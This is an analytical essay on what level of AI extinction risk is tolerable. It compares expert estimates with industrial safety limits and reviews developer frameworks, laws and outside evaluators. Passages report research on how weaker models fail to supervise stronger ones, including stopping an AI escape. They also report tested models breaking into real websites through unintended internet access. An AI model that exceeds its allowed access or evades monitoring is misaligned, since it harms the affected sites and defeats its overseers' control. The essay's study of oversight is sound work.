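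The defence is also weaker when several companies use it. Each may believe it is the most careful, but they can't all be right, and each becomes a rival that the others cite as a reason to continue. If Russell is right that all the chief executives would like to stop, an agreement they could verify and enforce would remove the defence. A developer who offers it sincerely should want such an agreement, and lobbying against one weakens the developer's defence.

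Some philosophers would reject the defence even if the numbers supported it. In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do more harm. Williams thought George couldn't decide by comparing the results alone, because he also has to consider what he himself would be doing. But if joining might lower the chance that everyone dies from 24% to 16%, it would be hard to tell the people at risk that a developer's avoiding a part in the harm mattered more. If joining does lower the risk that much, there is a strong case that the developer may join.

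That would not give the developer the authority to decide for everyone else. Suppose a bus driver collapses at the wheel and a passenger takes over. Nobody gave her permission, but she is right to do it because it makes everyone safer. She may not choose a new destination, drive past a safe place to stop, or refuse to hand over to a qualified driver. The emergency justifies only what she does to reduce the danger, and only until someone better placed can take over.

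A careful developer could have a similar justification for working on superintelligence. It would then owe the public an honest account of the danger, and would have to stop if an authority with standing told it to. Leading the race would not give it the right to decide when to launch. The comparison favors developers, because the passenger did nothing to cause the emergency, whereas each company's progress is one of the reasons its rivals don't stop.

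## How much risk has been treated as tolerable

An authority entitled to decide for everyone would still have to determine how much risk is acceptable. Regulators have set limits on the risk of death from reactors, factories and airliners, all far below Hubinger's 10%. For extinction by AI there are only proposals and calculations, in which the tolerable risk ranges from one in a billion per year to a single gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

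### Limits in other industries

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangers at work, classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, these three bands come from a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. People may tolerate a risk in the middle band for the sake of the benefits, but only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. That requires the operator to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the extra safety is worth.

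In the bands used by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the risk of death becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year for a member of the public and 1 in 1,000 for a worker. Below 1 in a million per year, it is broadly acceptable for both. Risktec, a consultancy, reports that HSE chose the limit for workers because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced. The limits therefore partly reflect the risks British society tolerated at the time.

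HSE is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

Under the safety goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. About 5 Americans in 10,000 die in accidents each year, so the limit is about 1 in 2 million a year. A matching goal covers cancer deaths. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) traces the goals to the inquiry into Three Mile Island and notes that they were never a regulation, although they influenced several.

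Aircraft designers must make any failure that would destroy an airliner "extremely improbable", which American and European regulators take to mean a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. The regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed new designs one serious accident from system faults per 10 million hours, assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided that allowance equally among them.

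### How the AI figures compare

Hubinger's lowest figure, 10% over ten years, is equivalent to a constant risk of 1.05% a year.

| Limit | Yearly risk of death | How many times higher 1.05% is |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 10.5 |
| HSE, upper limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 105 |
| Aviation, all system failures, for a passenger who flies 100 hours a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1,050 |
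| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 10,500 |
| NRC, sudden death near a reactor | 1 in 2 million | 21,000 |

If Hubinger's figure were 100 times too high, the risk would still be slightly above the British limit for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is much less worried, giving a 2% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. If such a catastrophe gave a person a one in ten chance of dying, their annual risk would be about 1 in 12,000. HSE would call this tolerable only if developers had taken every reasonably practicable precaution.

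The comparison is imperfect, partly because regulators usually apply these limits to estimates they can check. An engineer can work out how often a valve sticks from the records of thousands of valves, whereas Hubinger's figure is one person's degree of belief. That difference doesn't exempt AI from the British approach, because *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the three bands as applying to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable".

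The limits also assume that most people survive an accident and can learn from it. Nobody could learn from extinction, which is a reason for a stricter limit. If HSE's rule for accidents with 50 deaths became stricter in proportion to the number killed, the limit for killing everyone would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE never meant the rule to cover extinction, and nobody could show that an AI system met this limit.

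Developers could reply that their technology might bring far greater benefits than a power station. British regulators accept that limits can vary for reasons like this. According to nuclear guidance available from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, people may find the risks of some industries more tolerable than those of others, but it must still be clear what the risks are and within what limits they should be regulated. No government has made this clear for extinction by AI.

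### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere arose in 1942, when a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to work out how such a bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse their neighbours, until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton.

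Hans Bethe made the first calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Emil Konopinski and others then did fuller calculations at Los Alamos, comparing the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Where the physicists were unsure, they exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily, and the losses were still larger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their report's conclusion that a self-sustaining reaction was not likely "whatever the temperature".

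Later work strengthened the conclusion. In 1975 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion, more than seven times as powerful as the largest ever set off, and assumed reaction rates far above those physicists had measured. Batzel (1975) reported in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* that the reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy, and he called ignition "completely impossible".

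In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) argues that those in charge of the Trinity test, the first atomic bomb explosion, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, did not know it was safe. He notes that Konopinski's report ends with a call for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. But the report is dated August 1946, 13 months after the test, and covers much larger bombs as well. Bethe told Horgan that during the test he worried only that the bomb would fizzle. Teller was a little less sure. He wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts at the time of the test.

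People who cite Trinity as a precedent for AI often mention the three-in-a-million figure that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton. According to her 1959 magazine account, he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than that.

This is weak evidence that such a limit existed. Buck was writing 14 years after the test, and nobody has found a wartime document containing the number. Compton wrote in his 1956 memoir that the bombs must never be made without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea, but he gave no probability. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that Compton had never seen his calculations. The number has also changed in retellings. Horgan gives it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives it as three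 in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal.

The evidence about who decided is better. Nautilus reports that Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to continue because German scientists might build a bomb first. They were two scientists in a secret programme, so they could not have asked the public. Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so that reason no longer applied, but most of the physicists involved considered the question closed.

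The following March, Bethe (1946) gave the public an explanation in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The American navy was then preparing to explode a bomb under water, and Percy Bridgman, a Nobel-winning physicist from outside the project, feared that it might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that, to an outsider, the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

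### Tegmark's number and Russell's limit

Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", his name for the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he says it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He thinks that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, they would create political pressure for safety measures.

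Tegmark's own estimate is about 90%. He and three colleagues at MIT, led by Joshua Engels, studied how well weaker AI models can supervise stronger ones. They used four games as stand-ins for real supervision, including one in which the stronger model hides a flaw in a computer program and the weaker model looks for it. The results below are for a gap in ability that would let the stronger player win about ten of every eleven games in an ordinary contest such as chess.

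| Game | How often supervision succeeds |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate between stronger models | 51.7% |
| Finding the liar in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues published their method, so outsiders can criticise it. But the chance of failure ranges from 48% to 91% depending on the game, and nobody knows which game is most like supervising a superintelligence. The researchers acknowledge that playing the part of an escaping AI is very different from escaping. A company that did the calculation itself could also pick the tests that produced the lowest estimate of risk.

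The name "Compton constant" is slightly misleading too, because in Buck's story three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept, whereas Tegmark's number is an estimate of the risk. A company that calculated a risk of 90%, or 0.9%, would still need to know what level was low enough.

Stuart Russell told Whitworth that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concluded that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Using Hubinger's figure of 1.05% a year, they would be one million to ten million times too dangerous. Russell told NDTV that he wants governments to set a limit for each kind of harm. He also wants developers to prove before release that their products meet those limits.

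Russell's starting figure for meltdowns is questionable. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports him using one meltdown in a million years rather than one in ten million. The American guideline that Engels and colleagues cite for serious damage to a reactor core is much looser, at one in 10,000 a year. Regulators can tolerate that partly because a containment building should keep most of the radiation in. Russell also gives no reason why extinction should be only ten to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown that might kill nobody.

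Counting expected deaths makes his limit easier to defend. A one in 100 million yearly chance of killing eight billion people means 80 expected deaths a year, about as many as in a bad coach crash. Häggström calculates that at one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000 a year. He is wary of relying on such sums, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can justify almost anything.

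A developer could hardly prove that it met Russell's limit. The chance of a serious error in its safety argument would have to be close to or below one in 100 million, and even physicists' arguments about particle colliders have contained mistakes. For now, the limit would amount to a ban on superintelligence. Russell would probably accept that, since he has signed a call for such a ban.

Others would tolerate far more risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% probability of extinction in return for advanced AI, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". He argues that AI might save humanity from other dangers.

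Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. The leading companies together could release that many models in a few years. A limit on extinction risk therefore has to cover all developers combined over a stated period.

### Growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones examined in 2024 how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In his basic example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, almost the same rate as Hubinger's lowest figure implies. After T years, society stops using the AI and keeps the wealth it has gained. A planner chooses T to make this product as large as possible:

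e^(−0.01T) × u(c), where c = e^(0.10T)

The first part is the chance of surviving for T years. The second is the wellbeing that people get from consumption c, with today's consumption set at 1. Jones uses a standard formula for wellbeing:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1

The constant ū reflects the value of being alive, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life today is worth about six times a year's consumption, roughly what economists infer from how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death.

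A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption. Its value rises as the economy grows, because richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ. The planner should stop when the value reaches ten years' consumption, because ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted |
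|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so becoming 55 times richer justifies a one in three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify at most a one in seven risk. If the yearly risk were above 1.67%, the planner would never use the AI, whatever the value of γ.

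Bostrom, summarizing Jones's work, notes that the acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. People who already have plenty of money may still badly want another 50 years.

The basic model assumes that the danger ends when society stops using the AI, which would be false if a superintelligence had escaped human control. It also keeps the risk at 1% every year, so waiting for safer AI has no benefit in the model. Bostrom mentions Houlden's later extension of the model, in which a pause can improve safety.

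Another objection is that the planner looks at average consumption, which could rise even if the farmer in Malawi got none of the growth. By Jones's formula, someone whose income stayed the same should accept none of the risk. Including future generations makes less difference than one might expect, because they would inherit the wealth if humanity survived and would never exist if it didn't. They matter much more when waiting could reduce the risk.

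### Bostrom's case for launching soon

Bostrom's 97% comes from a comparison of two life expectancies. He takes people now alive to have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. With x as the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years if

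(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

The result depends heavily on the medical forecast. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In his models, the best wait is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Launching early is best if safety improves very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers would learn most from studying the actual system.

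These short delays rest partly on a simplification that makes waiting look worse than it is. Bostrom's basic model gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so about 12% of people would die during a five-year wait. If research during that wait cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, launching now would give an average of 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years of life. Waiting would give almost as many, about 1,117, including the years lived during the wait.

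But a death rate of 1 in 40 a year would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the 170,000 a day (about 62 million a year) that Bostrom cites. People have about 40 years left on average, but most will die towards the end of that time rather than at an even rate. At the real death rate, fewer than 4% would die during the five years of waiting. Waiting would then give an average of about 1,218 years of life, which is clearly better.

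Leaving out future generations matters even more. Counting them makes the case for waiting much stronger, because extinction, unlike deaths from old age during a five-year delay, would end humanity's future. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says he had planned a second analysis that included future generations but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". By contrast, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

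Even someone who counts only living people could object that the paper leaves out much of what they care about. A reader told Bostrom that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He had already argued that concern for children, which favours waiting, is roughly balanced by concern for elderly parents, who can't wait. No similar concern seems to balance the wish for the world to go on.

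Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are badly off and finds that this usually favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. This holds only if the benefits reach them. If a cure for ageing came to poor countries decades late, many of the people whose hardship justified the earlier launch would already have died.

### What the public would accept

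Pollsters usually ask people how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much it worries them, and seldom, if ever, ask what the highest acceptable risk would be. An estimate of the risk doesn't show how much risk someone would accept, since people who agree about the danger may disagree about whether to accept it, as Coxon and Hubinger did.

A direct question would be hard to word. The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with percentages and odds suggests that the answers would depend heavily on the format, so a government could choose whichever answer suited it. A useful survey would at least try both formats, identify who would benefit, and include the option of waiting for a safer system.

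Before finalising *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE consulted the British public on its proposed limits and the reasoning behind them. It received just over 150 responses. Most were favourable, and many represented several interested parties. No one has consulted the public as much about the risk of extinction from AI, but HSE's respondents chose to reply, so they weren't a representative sample of the millions the limits would cover.

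## How developers decide today and what the law requires

No government has decided how high a risk of extinction is tolerable, so AI developers judge for themselves whether each new model is safe enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and who approves a release. At all three, people inside the company make the final decision. At Anthropic one of them is Amodei, who puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

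### The companies' own frameworks

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Staff specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release may continue. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body that has no financial interest in the company and can elect some of its directors, and over time a majority.

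The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models pose the same danger anyway. For example, if Anthropic thought a model was seriously dangerous but expected a competitor to release an equally dangerous one within weeks, its executives could not go ahead on their own authority. Requiring more people to approve such decisions is sensible, because the argument that someone else would build it can be used to excuse almost anything. But the Trust is a weaker check than it looks, because the founders and employees together can overrule it, according to Mowshowitz.

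Anthropic decides which precautions a model needs based on what the model can do. Two of its thresholds concern help with chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage because people rely on them so heavily. The fourth, automated research, is closest to the recursive self-improvement that worries Hubinger. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration looked likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if more computing power and better methods normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

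These thresholds all describe what a model can do. Anthropic can test whether a model does a researcher's job, but nobody can test whether the chance of extinction is above or below 1%. However, capability thresholds don't specify how much risk the company will accept once a model has crossed them. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but it doesn't say how strong the argument must be.

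Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now treats the strictest precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show that their models are safe and Anthropic can't yet match their precautions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about these limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

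OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also uses capabilities. Its second version, which OpenAI first applied to its o3 model in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

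Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025, partly to cover the danger of "rogue AI", as the Future of Life Institute noted. The September version sets "Critical Capability Levels" and relies on tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and one of Google's internal governance bodies decides whether the argument is good enough.

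None of the three frameworks requires an estimate of the overall probability of extinction. Anthropic's comes closest, because it counts existential threats as catastrophic risks and requires an overall assessment of these risks and an explanation of whether the benefits justify them. In practice, the company expresses its assessments in words rather than numbers.

### "Low" this summer and 10% this decade

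Anthropic's wording on the risk from misaligned models has become less reassuring. Bowman and colleagues called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. Anthropic used almost the same phrase in February 2026, and in an April update still called the risk very low but higher than before. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic raised it to "low" in its August report, partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

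The August report runs to 186 pages and covers the models Anthropic was using on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. Mowshowitz goes through the report's argument in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic defines the risk as the catastrophic harm expected from misaligned models after allowing for safeguards. It divides this into harm from misalignment it knows about and from misalignment it has missed, and argues that both are small. For example, it thinks its models are poor at hiding their reasoning, so it would probably detect a model planning serious sabotage. These arguments supported a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. This is a rough version of the correction Ord and colleagues recommend for arguments that may be flawed.

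Mowshowitz agreed with the rating but doubted that Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving. In one set of tests, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Like Ibrahim's "not zero", though, "low" can mean very different probabilities. The report also covers only three dangers, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The report therefore doesn't estimate the total risk of extinction from AI.

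A "low" rating for the July models is compatible with Hubinger's "more than 10%", which mainly concerns their successors. If the risk that AI kills everyone were 1 in 10,000 this year and doubled every year, the total over ten years would be about 10%, with about half of that in the tenth year. An executive could honestly call the first year's risk low, although 1 in 10,000 a year is the level at which Britain's HSE considers a risk to the public unacceptable.

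The example also shows that a company deciding one report at a time could approve every step, with each year's risk only somewhat worse than the last, without ever deciding whether to accept a 10% risk. Anthropic does consider whether misaligned models could corrupt their successors, and it must outline its plans for managing future risks. But its policy doesn't require executives to estimate the danger of the whole course or explain why the benefits justify it.

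### Europe, California and New York

Laws in the European Union, California and New York mostly require developers of highly capable AI models to write down how they judge the risk and to show some of the results to others. Developers don't need a licence to train these models comparable to the one a company needs to run a nuclear reactor.

| Law | Who sets the limit | Who sees the assessment | Can anyone refuse permission? |
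|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | The developer | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Not in advance, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model later |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The public, in summary; a state office gets summaries about internal use | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The public, in summary; a new state office oversees developers | No |

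The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control. A developer can show compliance by following the code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the code, a developer writes a framework that states its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it may proceed only if the model meets them. A template for these frameworks by METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, therefore includes a step called "risk acceptance determination".

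The developer sends its framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, and doesn't have to wait for approval. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to demand changes, order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are the strongest powers in the table, but they would be of little use if a superintelligence escaped from a laboratory in California before it went on sale.

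California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework with thresholds they choose themselves, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, where self-improving AI would probably appear first. The company sends summaries about those models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them.

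The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, based on the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz gives for its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the Californian law, and it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The state could therefore penalise it for departing from the framework, but probably not from the policy.

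New York came closer to setting a limit on risk. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature make it more like California's law, and the amended act dropped the ban. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

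Illinois has gone further on checking. From 2028, large developers there will have to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The audits will check compliance, so a company could pass by following its rules even if those rules allowed it to run a large risk.

The federal government has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the government has its own AI security framework but has declined to publish it, and that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for voluntary testing.

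### The pledges of 12 September

Three days after that report, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators would be able to see much of what an employee sees. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI within hours.

Evaluators had worked under much tighter restrictions before. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Evaluators also usually saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind a recent attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose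 much earlier in development. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means.

Anthropic has done more to keep its promise. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

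METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speed-up came from AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

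Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them rested on missing evidence. That is better than needing the company's approval, but readers still have to take METR's word for a lot.

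The episode also shows why it matters who defines a threshold. On 8 July, a week before the date that the August risk report covers, Anthropic had revised its definition of automated research. The revised definition excludes cases where AI tools only keep progress steady, even if progress would have slowed by half without them because good ideas were running out. The rationale is that steady progress needn't lead to a runaway acceleration. This reasoning is defensible, and Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define. Mowshowitz nevertheless expects developers to modify a threshold, or find a way round it, when a model that seems harmless crosses it.

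In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has crossed even the revised threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Crossing it would require the company to get a full outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, but would not by itself require the company to stop.

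OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

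In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where they might learn what worries staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

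Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, point out in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that the companies both engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds the evaluators apply. Better access would not change this. Landemore and Tang think competitors would slow down together if each could be sure the others were doing so, but that evaluators on these terms "cannot reassure a rival, let alone a rival government".

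In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its "very low" risk rating for automated research. This partly answers the complaint that developers engage their own evaluators, since an invited evaluator can evidently still contradict the developer. It may not convince the Chinese government, which can't see the redacted evidence and has no particular reason to trust a California nonprofit.

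The complaint about thresholds is harder to answer, because METR can report that a model has crossed a threshold, but Anthropic sets the thresholds and its executives decide what to do next. More access would improve METR's measurements without giving anyone outside the company a say in how much danger is acceptable. Anthropic acknowledges much of this in its policy, which says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate.

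## Independent experts as judges of the figures

If developers are poor judges of the risk their systems pose, the obvious alternative is to ask experts who don't work for them. These experts would need to see evidence that companies keep private, such as incident reports and tests of unreleased models. To judge extinction risk, they would need to know about governments and armies as well as AI. They should have nothing to gain from a high or low estimate, and they would need a method that others could check and repeat, as Rasmussen's team had for its reactor study.

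Few people can meet all of these conditions. Many of the best testers of advanced AI learned their skills at the companies. Companies also tend to require testers to keep what they see confidential, as METR found at Anthropic, so nobody else can repeat the work.

### Two international panels

The nearest thing to an official scientific account of AI risk is a yearly report that governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on advice from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, chairs the project. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the companies that commented on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the text. The report makes no policy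 recommendations.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. To cause this, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. In February 2026 they saw early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control.

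They put no probability on it. They report that expert opinion "varies greatly", from people who find such scenarios implausible to people who take extinction seriously. The gaps they list in the evidence help to explain why they give no figure. Researchers lack detailed models of how people might lose control, and can't yet tell whether today's systems are a guide to the behaviour of far more capable ones. The contributors would also have struggled to agree on a number. The senior advisers include Hinton, who puts the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Narayanan, who thinks governments shouldn't act on such figures. Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, was one of the writers.

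The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara, and will serve until February 2029. The United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) require one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

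The panel published its first findings in July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The members warn that the danger of losing control grows as AI systems act more independently, and that reliable ways of keeping control are lacking. They give no probability either. Le Poidevin quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. This statement, like Ibrahim's "not zero", is compatible with almost any probability.

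The panel does not object to all expert forecasts, since it quotes a median forecast of AI's effect on American productivity by 2030 from a survey of economists, AI researchers and superforecasters. A politically neutral body can also state probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which is also supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, calls many of its findings "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90%. But the IPCC has long temperature records and climate models that other scientists can run, and the AI panel has nothing comparable for loss of control.

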